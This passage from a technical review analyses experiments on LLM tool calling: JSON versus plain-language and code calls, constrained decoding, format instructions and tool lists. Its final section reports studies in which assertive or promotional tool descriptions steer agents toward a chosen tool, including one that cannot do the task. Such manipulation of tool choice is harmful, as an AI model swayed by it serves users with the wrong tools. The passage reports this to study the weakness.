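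The two prompts also differed in when they allowed a tool call. The native prompt allowed calls only for topics that the user "clearly mentioned", while the NLT prompt also allowed them for relevant topics. In one test, a customer finds the lawn seats expensive and wishes they could lower the cost. The expected answer is the discounts tool, but the customer never mentions a discount, so a model that followed the native prompt literally would fail. In the mental health setting, a person who feels trapped and sees no future should trigger the safety tool, even though they don't name the topic either. This difference in wording could account for a fair part of the gap.

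Two further flaws matter less. First, the native runs gave the model the tool descriptions twice, once in the system prompt and once in the API's tool definitions. This duplication must explain much of the drop in input tokens, from 1,070 to 563 per trial, which Johnson and colleagues attribute mainly to JSON boilerplate. Second, in one of the paraphrased native prompts, the tool for recalling an earlier conversation has the description of the website tool. This error seems to have done little harm, because native accuracy was no lower with the paraphrased prompts than with the originals.

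The lack of parameters also limits the result, because a weather tool marked YES cannot run until something supplies the city. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends plain language to requests with arguments. One model writes the request in words, and a second model attached to the tool converts it into arguments that fit the schema. The system beat three commercial models by an average of 6% over five benchmarks. It also has a planner, a router and a verifier that sends failed steps back for another try, so it is unclear from these scores how much the plain-language request contributed.

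### The replication

Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with 14 models and 8,560 trials. They did not have the original code, so they wrote their own and rebuilt the prompts from the published appendix. Accuracy averaged 47.4% with native calls and 62.3% with NLT, and 11 of the 14 models did better with NLT. GPT-5 scored about the same with both, at 80.3% with native calls and 81.9% with NLT. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 33.7 points with NLT, though they had data for only three of the four conditions in each format.

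The average depends heavily on how they scored runs with errors. If a model produced errors in at least 70 of a condition's 80 trials, they counted the whole condition as 0%. The rule is reasonable, because a model that produces errors in 76 trials and gets the other four right should not score 100%. It affected all the native conditions of two models. Mistral 7B has no native tool calling, so it was certain to score zero, and Qwen3-VL produced 307 errors in 320 native trials. Without the rule, the average for native calls would be 51.9% and the gain would be 10.4 points instead of 14.9.

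Qwen3-VL also has more weight in the native average than in the NLT average, because the overall figures average over conditions. It contributed four zeros to the native average and only one score, 33.8%, to the NLT average. If each model counts once, the mean gain is 12.5 points over all 14 models and about 8.5 points without Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL. These two models produced 627 of the 755 errors with native calls, so they also account for most of the 93% reduction in errors that Somma and colleagues consider the most important result for deployment.

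Claude Sonnet 4 probably belongs with these two models. It had the largest gain in the replication, from 18.8% to 61.9%, yet it scored 85.3% with native calls in the original study. Six of the 32 messages (18.75%) require no tool, so Claude would get exactly this score if the program never registered any of its calls, just as Minerva-7B scored points on BFCL for abstaining. The results list no errors for Claude, but a lost call might not cause one. Somma and colleagues themselves suspect a problem with how they accessed the model. If Claude is also excluded, the remaining 11 models gain about 5 points on average.

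Seven models have scores for both native calls and NLT in both studies, and these scores (in per cent) depend heavily on the set-up.

| Model | Original, native | Original, NLT | Replication, native | Replication, NLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 94.1 | 18.8 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 78.4 | 94.7 | 69.7 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.2 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8 | 95.0 | 82.1 | 48.3 |
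| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 92.2 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.6 | 82.5 | 59.4 | 79.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 39.7 | 90.0 | 67.8 | 67.2 |

Kimi K2's gain of 50 points disappeared in the replication, where its native score was much better and its NLT score much worse. The mean gain of the seven models was 17 points in the original study and 8 in the replication. Only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 nano gained more than 10 points in both studies without a suspicious native score. NLT was also less dependable than the original results suggest. DeepSeek-R1, which Johnson and colleagues tested only with NLT, scored 94.1% in their study and 55.0% in the replication, on the same 32 messages.

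### Scripts in place of JSON calls

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script that calls the tools as functions, and the harness runs it. The harness also gives the model typed stubs, which are function headings with each tool's name, parameters and types. The two forms look like this for the weather in two cities.

```
JSON, one object per call
{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Boston, MA"}}
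{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Denver, CO"}}

Code, one script for both
from stubs import get_current_weather
for city in ["Boston, MA", "Denver, CO"]:
    print(get_current_weather(location=city))
```

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared tool calls written as code, an approach it named CodeAct, with calls in JSON and in a fixed text format across 17 models. Open-weight models were weak at JSON even on single calls, where loops and variables give code no advantage. Llama-2-13b got 8.5% of these calls right in JSON, 37.3% in text and 38.1% in code. Closed models handled JSON well, and Wang and colleagues guessed that the developers had trained them for it. On 82 tasks that usually took several calls, code was the best or joint best format for 12 of the 17 models. GPT-4-1106-preview solved 74.4% of these tasks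 with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it also needed about two fewer turns per task with code. No open-weight model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

These models are long out of date, but the method has spread. Anthropic and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare offer versions of it. Both report large savings in tokens, according to *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026).

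In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They gave each model the same functions either as native JSON tools or as Python stubs, on 309 single-turn items from BFCL v4. A script that failed to run scored zero. They also built a separate set of 52 chains, in which one call needs the result of an earlier one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

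| Model | BFCL items, JSON | BFCL items, code | Chains, JSON | Chains, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 88.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 98.1 | 40.4 |
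| GPT-5 nano | 66.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 |

On the BFCL items, ten of the 14 models scored higher with code than with JSON, and Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well with both. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, which brings the average over all 14 models down to 77.0%, against 78.6% with JSON. The other 11 models average 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON. Each score has a margin of error of about four or five points, so most of the individual gains could be chance, but ten gains and no losses among these 11 models would be unlikely by chance.

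In scripts of several lines, all three losing models wrote a backslash and the letter n where a line break should have been, despite a warning in the prompt, and Python rejected the scripts. Patel and colleagues do not explain the mistake, but their set-up suggests a cause. The model submits its script as a string in a call to a tool named `execute`. If that call is sent as JSON, as tool calls normally are, every line break in the string has to be written as backslash-n, and a model that adds an extra backslash breaks the script. In such a system, the model has to write both the Python and the JSON that contains it correctly.

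Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation. This fits GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the oldest OpenAI models in the test, but not GPT-5.4 mini, which came out seven months after GPT-5 nano and has a fault that GPT-5 nano lacks. A harness might recover most of the loss by repairing the line breaks before it runs the script, or by taking the script from a code block in ordinary text.

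### Chains, many parallel calls and long tool lists

Scripts ought to help most when one call depends on another, because a script can pass each result straight to the next call, while a model using JSON has to stop and wait for it. On the 52 chains, which had between 2 and 20 calls, six models did better with code, seven did worse and one did equally well. The text of the paper says that all the Claude models match or exceed their JSON scores, but Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13 and 15 points. Patel and colleagues report a lead of 18.8 points for code in chains of 12 or more calls, but only ten chains had more than 12, so a few chains could produce a lead of this size.

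The chains also don't show whether a model can use one tool's result as input to the next, because the stubs did no work and returned only the arguments they had received. One item asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then for the perimeter of a square whose side has that length. In the script that Patel and colleagues print, the model calls the circle function, doesn't use the result, computes 2 × π × 7 itself and passes the answer to the square function. This works for geometry, but the model could not compute a customer number or today's exchange rate without the first tool's result.

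The test of large numbers of parallel calls had 32 items, each with 7 to 48 independent calls. Ten of the 14 models got every item right in both forms. With code, GPT-5's score rose from 71.9% to 96.9%, and GPT-5 nano's from 78.1% to 87.5%. Only GPT-4.1 did worse with code, by 6 points. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini, which wrote so many broken scripts on the main items, made no mistakes on these.

On extra items that needed 60 to 100 calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made all the calls in JSON up to 70, but got 75% of the items right at 72 and none at 100. With code, it made all the calls even at 100. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls in JSON, so Sonnet's limit does not apply to JSON calls in general. Few applications need so many calls in one reply. Code starts to use fewer tokens than JSON much sooner, at about 26 calls, because a loop stays the same length while a list of JSON objects grows with each call.

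On BFCL's own parallel items, which need far fewer calls, the average score for code was 14 points lower, at 71.4% compared with 85.5%. Patel and colleagues attribute this drop largely to the three models with broken line breaks. The biggest gain, from 73.1% to 83.0%, came on user-contributed items that offer several functions to choose from.

In a final test, Patel and colleagues added unrelated tools until the model had 128 schemas to choose from. Average accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.3% with JSON and rose from 72.6% to 78.1% with code, so JSON was still ahead. Nearly all of the rise came from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, and the other 11 models hardly changed. The researchers call code robust on this evidence and suggest that the extra schemas helped some models find the right function. But GPT-5.4 mini went from 45.2% to 80.6%, and it is hard to see how irrelevant tools could help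 a model that much. It is more likely that fewer of its scripts broke. Each condition also had only 31 items.

### Tools that return something

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, fills the main gap in that study. He built a simulated company with 42 working tools in areas such as billing, customer records and deployments, and judged success by the state of the system after each task. He preregistered his plan and ran three open-weight models on 119 tasks. In the basic comparison, a model either received all the schemas and made JSON calls, or searched for stubs and wrote scripts. The second arrangement changes how the model finds tools as well as how it calls them. Rai also ran both forms behind a router, a small model that picks the tools in advance, which comes closer to isolating the form of the call. The figures are success rates in per cent.

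| Model | JSON, all tools | Code, with search | Router, JSON | Router, code | Code, with search, no return hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 82.4 | 98.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 67.2 | 16.0 |

Behind the router, code raised success by 16, 7 and 11 points. Some of this gain came from a fallback, since the code arrangement could return to JSON calls when a script failed, which happened in 13% of Nemotron's runs. Rai's main measure subtracts a penalty for tokens and time from the success rate. On that measure, only Qwen's gain from code held up when the analysis grouped tasks by template. Grouping is the fairer test because the 119 tasks come from 21 templates.

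The last column shows how much the scores depend on the stubs. In the other code runs, each stub came with a handwritten note describing what the tool returns, such as a list of records with certain fields. Without the notes, the stubs gave only the result's type, dictionary or list. Gemma lost 23 points and Nemotron 40, and both fell well below their scores with JSON calls. A model that writes a script needs the notes because it must handle results it has not seen, whereas a model that makes JSON calls sees each result before deciding what to do next. To write a script that picks the warmer of two cities, for example, a model must know whether the result has a temperature field and whether it is called `temperature` or `temp_c`.

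Rai wrote the notes himself and adjusted them on practice tasks, so the output descriptions that real servers publish might help less. The result still gives a developer moving from JSON to code a clear first step, which is to describe what each tool returns. It also casts doubt on comparisons whose stubs lacked these descriptions, because a poor score may be due more to the stubs than to the model.

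Scripts also keep bulky results out of the prompt. Nemotron used about 75,000 tokens per task with JSON calls and 7,600 with code. In Rai's practice runs, it failed several tasks with JSON because pages of log entries overflowed its context window (the amount of text it can read at once). So part of the advantage of code is unrelated to how well a model writes calls. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use in commercial products, shows something similar with more models. When the models could run code, they made far fewer separate tool calls on the tasks that needed the most calls, and their scores often improved. However, the models chose when to use code, so these were tasks on which they judged it useful.

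### Does the format compete with the task?

Johnson and colleagues suggest that strict syntax takes up capacity that a model would otherwise use to choose the right tool, and Somma and colleagues agree. The idea comes mostly from work on ordinary reasoning problems. *The Format Tax* (2026) and Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) report that structured output lowers some models' scores on these problems and that reasoning before formatting recovers most of the loss.

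The experiments on tool choice give this explanation little support. A call without parameters contains hardly any syntax, only a function's name and an empty set of arguments. The NLT format requires more text, a list of seven or eight topics with a verdict on each, and its outputs were longer, at 342 tokens on average against 248. Both prompts also asked for a thought before the choice. If the results on reasoning problems carry over, that should have removed most of the penalty, provided that the models did write the thought.

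The results with code are even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that strict formats take capacity away from the task. Python is at least as strict as JSON, and one mistake can lose every call in a script. Under this hypothesis, writing scripts should have hurt the models' performance as much as JSON did, but ten of the 14 models in the study by Patel and colleagues did better with scripts. The models that did worse made a mistake in encoding line breaks, which can ruin a script even when all its calls are correct.

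Somma and colleagues find that small models and reasoning models benefit most from NLT, as one would expect if small models had the least capacity to spare and reasoning models had the most reasoning to interrupt. But the results for models that reason before answering are mixed. DeepSeek-R1 gained 24 points and GPT-5 gained 1.6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 33.7. Of the two gpt-oss models, one gained 3.4 points and the other lost 6.4.

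Familiarity, the explanation that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits the results somewhat better. It accounts for the old Llama models, which could write a call in code or text but not in JSON, and for models such as GPT-5, which gain little from plain language now that their makers train them heavily on native calls. It does not explain why the GPT-5.6 models, which must have had much of the same training, gained 4 to 11 points from code. Their JSON scores were between 72% and 76%, below the 81.9% of the much older GPT-4o, and code only raised them to roughly that level. The open question is therefore why the newer models do so badly on these items with JSON. One possibility is that they tend not to call tools for easy questions, as happened when GPT-5 nano was given the quadratic equation.

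NLT's advantage more likely comes from its checklist and looser rule about relevance than from the absence of JSON. One could easily test this by putting the same checklist into JSON, with each topic as a key and true or false as its value, and giving both prompts the same relevance rule. If producing JSON interferes with the task, the plain-language version should still do better, and the difference should be larger for weaker models.

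## Experiments on strict formats: asking for them and enforcing them

A developer who wants the weather call in one exact format has three ways to get it. The prompt can tell the model to reply with only one JSON object. The harness can check the reply against the schema and send any error message back to the model for another try. Or the server can use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema, so the model cannot ignore the format as it could ignore an instruction. Studies of "structured output" often fail to distinguish these methods.

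### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one. For constrained decoding, the server turns the schema into rules that list which tokens may come next at each point, and gives all other tokens a probability of zero. *The Format Tax* writes this as

$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]$$

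where $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. The table follows the arguments of a weather call through this process, with both fields required and in a fixed order. Real tokens may be longer or shorter than these pieces.

| Written so far | What may come next | Examples of what the server blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` | "Sure", a code fence, an angle bracket |
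| `{` | `"location"` | `"city"`, `}` |
| `{"location":` | An opening quotation mark | `42`, `null` |
| `{"location": "Bos` | More text, or a closing quotation mark | A raw line break |
| `{"location": "Boston"` | A comma | `}`, because the unit is still missing |
| `{"location": "Boston", "unit": "` | `celsius` or `fahrenheit` | `kelvin` |
| The same, with `celsius"` added | `}` | A third field |

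The result always fits the schema unless the model runs out of tokens, but its values can still be wrong. The location can be any string, so Paris is as valid as Boston. Suppose the user wants kelvin, and the model gives `kelvin` a probability of 60%, `fahrenheit` 30% and `celsius` 10%. Once the server blocks `kelvin`, the probability of `fahrenheit` rises to 75%, and nothing in the output shows that `kelvin` was more likely. If the request leaves the city unclear, the model cannot reply with a question, because it has to fill in the location.

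Strict modes differ in how much they enforce. OpenAI's JSON mode requires valid JSON but no particular schema, while its later mode, switched on with `"strict": true`, makes the output follow the developer's schema. According to an explanation Willison quotes, OpenAI's function calling can return a sentence to the user along with the call, but Structured Outputs, its mode for JSON answers, returns only the JSON. For open-weight models, Red Hat (2025) describes vLLM's structural tags, which let a model write freely, follow a schema only for the tool call, and then write freely again.

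### Asking nine models for JSON

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested instructions and retries without constrained decoding. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions in three steps: identifying the people or things involved, gathering facts and writing an answer. Each step had its own schema, included in the system prompt, and a program checked every reply. If a reply failed, the model received the error message and could try up to three more times. The table covers 3,364 attempts with the standard schemas and the plain version of the prompt.

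| Model | Failed attempts (%) | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1 | Code fence around the JSON |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4 | Code fence around the JSON |
| GPT-4o | 16.0 | Copied the schema instead of filling it in |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7 | Text over the length limit |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6 | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3 | Identifier in the wrong form |
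| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9 | Text over the length limit |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1 | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5 | Identifier in the wrong form |

A code fence is the line of three backticks that chat models put before and after code. The plain prompt already forbade code fences, prose and explanations. Verma also wrote an emphatic prompt, which opened with "CRITICAL", required a brace as the first character and warned that the program would reject anything else. A third prompt consisted of the plain one plus an example of a correct reply and an example of a fenced reply marked as incorrect. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 received all three prompts. The figures are percentages of attempts.

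| Result for Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | Emphatic | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 64.9 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| Code fence | 49.0 | 33.9 | 25.0 |
| Text too long, including text inside a fence | 37.8 | 30.2 | 36.9 |

Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt works best, because he ran them at different times and did not match the questions. The counts do support the narrower claim that Haiku used fences less often with the emphatic prompt and with the examples. With the plain prompt, it fenced all 475 of its first attempts. The 30 runs with the emphatic prompt had 90 first attempts but only about 64 fenced replies in total, so at least 26 first attempts had no fence. With the examples, at least half of the first attempts had none. A different mix of questions could hardly explain such a change. Neither prompt added anything about length, and overlong text remained common with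 both.

Retries also removed fences. After one error message, 240 of Haiku's 475 second attempts passed and 165 still had a fence. No later attempt had one. But the error message reported only invalid JSON, so Haiku got no feedback on other mistakes inside the fence. In all 24 steps where Haiku used up its retries, the last reply contained text that was too long. If the harness had removed the fence before checking each reply, that change alone would have made 45% of Haiku's fenced replies and 90% of Sonnet 5's valid.

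Some failures were due more to the schema than to the model. When Verma rechecked Sonnet 4.6's replies with higher length limits, all 18 length failures passed. A GPT-5.6 model used `888_7th_avenue` as the identifier for a street address, which failed because identifiers had to start with a letter.

### Five wrappers around the same question

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, asked the same questions with five different wrappers, the text that sets the form of the answer. The wrappers asked for a plain answer, a JSON object, labelled lines, labelled lines between begin and end markers, or reasoning followed by an answer. Four models each answered 200 questions from each of seven tasks, five times per wrapper, for a total of 140,000 replies. For each model and task, the index is the accuracy with the best wrapper minus the accuracy with the worst. A second index measures the same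 gap for readability, the share of replies from which a program could extract an answer. These are the averages of both indexes over the seven tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in readability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

With the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence. The program could read only 2.8% of them, and accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta finds that readability strongly predicts accuracy (r = 0.825), but this is partly because unreadable answers count as wrong. A more tolerant parser would probably have shrunk the gaps for Phi-4. The test also limited replies to 24 tokens, which left hardly any room for the reasoning that one wrapper asked for. All four models are old, and Qwen2.5 72B was by far the largest, so its stability may be due to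 its size.

Both studies tested structured answers, not function calls. Their lesson about parsers still applies, since a strict parser can also miss a correct call inside a code fence. The damage may be worse with function calls, because a harness that treats the fenced call as an ordinary reply never starts a retry. The failure rates do not carry over, because developers train their models on native call formats and neither study let the models choose whether to use the format.

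### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the main dispute about strict formats with *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They compared free text, a request for a format such as JSON, JSON mode, and a two-step method in which the model answered freely and then converted its answer. On maths problems and word puzzles, stricter formats generally lowered scores. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

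Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On a task that involved joining the last letters of words, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. Parsing errors also contributed, although Tam and colleagues say they were not the main cause. When they added a schema to the request for JSON, Claude 3 Haiku's score on grade-school maths fell from 87.0% to 23.4%. They report that 60% of its JSON replies on that task had parsing errors, nearly enough to account for the whole drop.

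Their own later test with GPT-4o-mini suggests that enforcement was not the cause. On the maths problems, the model scored 91.7% with OpenAI's strict schema mode, 87.2% when they only asked for a format, 87.0% in JSON mode and 94.6% in free text. The strict schema also beat JSON mode and the plain request on both other reasoning tasks.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software. He found that one of the JSON-mode prompts contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, give a schema or mention JSON. He then repeated three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Constrained decoding scored slightly higher than free generation on all three, at 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The 4-point gain was on the letter puzzle, which had 150 questions, so it amounts to about six answers. The results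 undermine the original figures for this model, but the gains are too small to support Kurt's claim that structured generation improves performance.

Castillo (2024), who has no product to defend, found mixed results in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*. Google's software sorted the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". When he renamed the answer field "solution", Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93.0% on the maths problems with an enforced schema, compared with 47.8% in the original study. Free text scored 93.7%. On a task about tracking swapped objects, however, the enforced schema scored 86.2%, the schema in the prompt 92.3% and free text 97.2%, so correcting the order did not remove the whole loss. Google has since released new software that seems to fix the sorting.

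Later experiments also found losses, but only for some models and tasks. In *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025), reasoning plans in plain language beat plans in JSON by up to a relative 18.9% on a maths benchmark. *The Format Tax* measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In six open-weight models, asking alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and sometimes improved.

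Fan reports the opposite for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score on hard maths problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON. A long prose prompt that asked for the same content without JSON gave 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop. But Fan's schema also asked for the known values, the approach and a check of every step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. That probably explains most of the conflict between the two studies. GPT-4o-mini's score also fell, by 28 points, and it fell as much with four times the token limit, so the limit did not cause that drop. The model scored 51% in JSON mode and 34% with the long schema, which suggests that the extra fields did more harm than the JSON.

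### Strict modes on function calls

Fan also tried a forced function call on the same maths problems, using a function that only submitted the answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% in free text to 10%, because it wrote the arguments without any reasoning before them. When the call was optional, the model used the function only 8 times in 100 and scored 57%. GPT-4o wrote text and a call together in 70 of 100 replies, with no loss of accuracy. Requiring a call on every turn may therefore prevent a model from reasoning before it answers, unless it can think before its visible reply.

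One remedy is to start enforcing the format later. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let a model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, then apply the schema. Structural tags in vLLM could do much the same for tool calls, since the model can write ordinary text before the call begins.

Enforcement reliably prevents invented function names. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), two models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters could choose only from the valid names, but without reasoning first, they still chose the wrong function in 24.5% and 9.5% of cases. With 32 tokens of reasoning, all remaining failures were in the arguments. The 7B model then scored 63.5% with enforced names, but 83.0% with a prompt that had it choose a function as part of its reasoning.

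The effect on declining to call a tool is more worrying, because a list of permitted function names may leave the model no way to decline. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested a fairer version, in which the model could choose one of ten tool names or "None". Three small Qwen3 models answered 200 questions in English and Korean, once with a suitable tool on the list and once without. Constrained decoding both limits the permitted words and ends the reply early. To separate these effects, Lee had the models answer freely, then with a stop after the first line, and then with both the stop and the list of permitted answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

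| Model and language | No suitable tool: free | Stop only | Stop and list | Suitable tool: free | Stop only | Stop and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
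| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

Compared with free answers, full enforcement always helped the models find the right tool, but in four of the six cases it clearly made them worse at declining. According to Lee, *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) had found the same trade-off in English. A model that would have declined in a sentence must instead start with "None" or a tool name, and a tool name may be more probable. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the harm to declining rose steeply once enforcement blocked words that held about half of the model's probability.

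The smallest model's Korean results show why the stop needs to be tested separately. The stop lowered the model's rate of correct refusals by 20 points and the list raised it by nearly as much, so the rate was almost the same with full enforcement (63.5%) as when the model answered freely (64.0%). Across all the tests, the list turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals. Most of these (545) had previously contained no readable answer.

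For the 4B model, the stop alone produced most of the gain in choosing the right tool. Lee counts any reply that names two or more tools as wrong, so the long free-form answers may have failed only because they discussed the alternatives. The study covers only small models and tools without arguments, so larger models may lose less.

Developers can also accidentally suppress tool calls by enforcing a schema on the final answer while tools are available. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) tested six open-weight models on tasks that required a search. All six called tools in every trial without an answer schema and in no trial with one, even when the API setting required a call. Each model had only five trials per condition, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the schema directly interfered with tool calls. For example, a Qwen model starts a tool call with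 an angle bracket, and the JSON schema blocked that character throughout the reply. Unable to search, one model filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and another set a field named `need_search` to true.

Fine-tuning did not help, because it changes the probabilities a model assigns, and the server then sets the probabilities of blocked tokens to zero. GPT-5.4 mini kept calling tools with the schema on, so OpenAI's server presumably handles tool calls and the schema together. Li and colleagues restored the calls by running the model twice, first with tools and no schema, then with the schema and no tools. This requires at least one more model call per request. A grammar that allowed either a tool call or the final JSON object would in principle avoid the extra call.

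## Experiments on the tool list: names, descriptions, parameters and number of tools

A model has only the schema to use when it picks a tool and fills in the arguments. In the Boston example, the schema specifies that the tool reports current conditions, needs a city and state, and accepts two units. The model has no information about the service's speed, how often it fails or whether it covers Boston unless someone included it in the schema, and the model cannot check whether that information is correct. Models can therefore use two tools that run the same code at very different rates if their schemas differ.

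Many experiments offer a model several tools that would work equally well and count how often it picks each one. This measures what influences the model's choice, but fewer studies have measured whether the model then completes more tasks.

### Descriptions that advertise

Several later studies build on an experiment by Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), reported in May 2025 in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* and later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*. They edited a tool's description and had models choose between the edited tool and the original. In one edit, they added an assertive cue, which said that the tool was the most effective function for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. In others, they claimed that the tool was actively maintained, that a well-known company trusted it or that it had many users. They also tried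 adding usage examples and making the description longer or shorter.

With a combination of edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. When a model chooses between two tools, a ratio of ten to one means that one tool gets about 91% of the calls. Shares are better than ratios for comparing models, because ratios grow very quickly as the share approaches 100% (a 98% share is a ratio of 49 to 1).

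*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) reran two of the edits on newer models. The assertive cue alone raised the edited tool's share by 49 points in GPT-5.4 nano and 38 in GPT-5.4 mini, out of a possible gain of about 50. Wang also tested a pair of tools in which one description stated the ability the task needed and the other stated a worse one. This raised the first tool's share by 43 points in nano and 50 in mini, so nano responded slightly more to the assertive cue than to the relevant ability.

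Models differ more when more tools compete. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) added the assertive cue and three of the other claims to one tool out of five, and that tool's share rose from about 20% to between 38% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 90% (Grok 3 Mini). When the model first paraphrased all the descriptions in neutral language, the share fell to between 20% and 38%.

Wang's main experiment separated praise from information. Each trial offered two tools with the same basic description, and neutral filler kept the lengths equal. A script checked that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capability. The table gives the percentage-point change in the edited tool's share.

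| Added to one of the two descriptions | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative ("A world-class weather forecast tool") | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity among developers | +18 | +16 |
| Approval by experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of happy users | +6 | +4 |
| All four | +44 | +43 |
| A checkable specification, such as a 9 km forecast grid | +28 | +40 |

Superlatives therefore worked about as well as facts. All four kinds of praise together still added 35 and 31 points on types of tool that Wang had held back until the analysis was fixed, but the effects of single kinds were too uncertain to confirm. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, no single kind of praise had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the model chose a tool with full sales copy over one with a neutral description in 68% of trials.

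The effect of praise matters little to users if both tools work, so Wang also tested praise on a tool that could not do the job. When the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it, with or without praise. When the tool had a numerical limit too low for the task, adding all four kinds of praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%.

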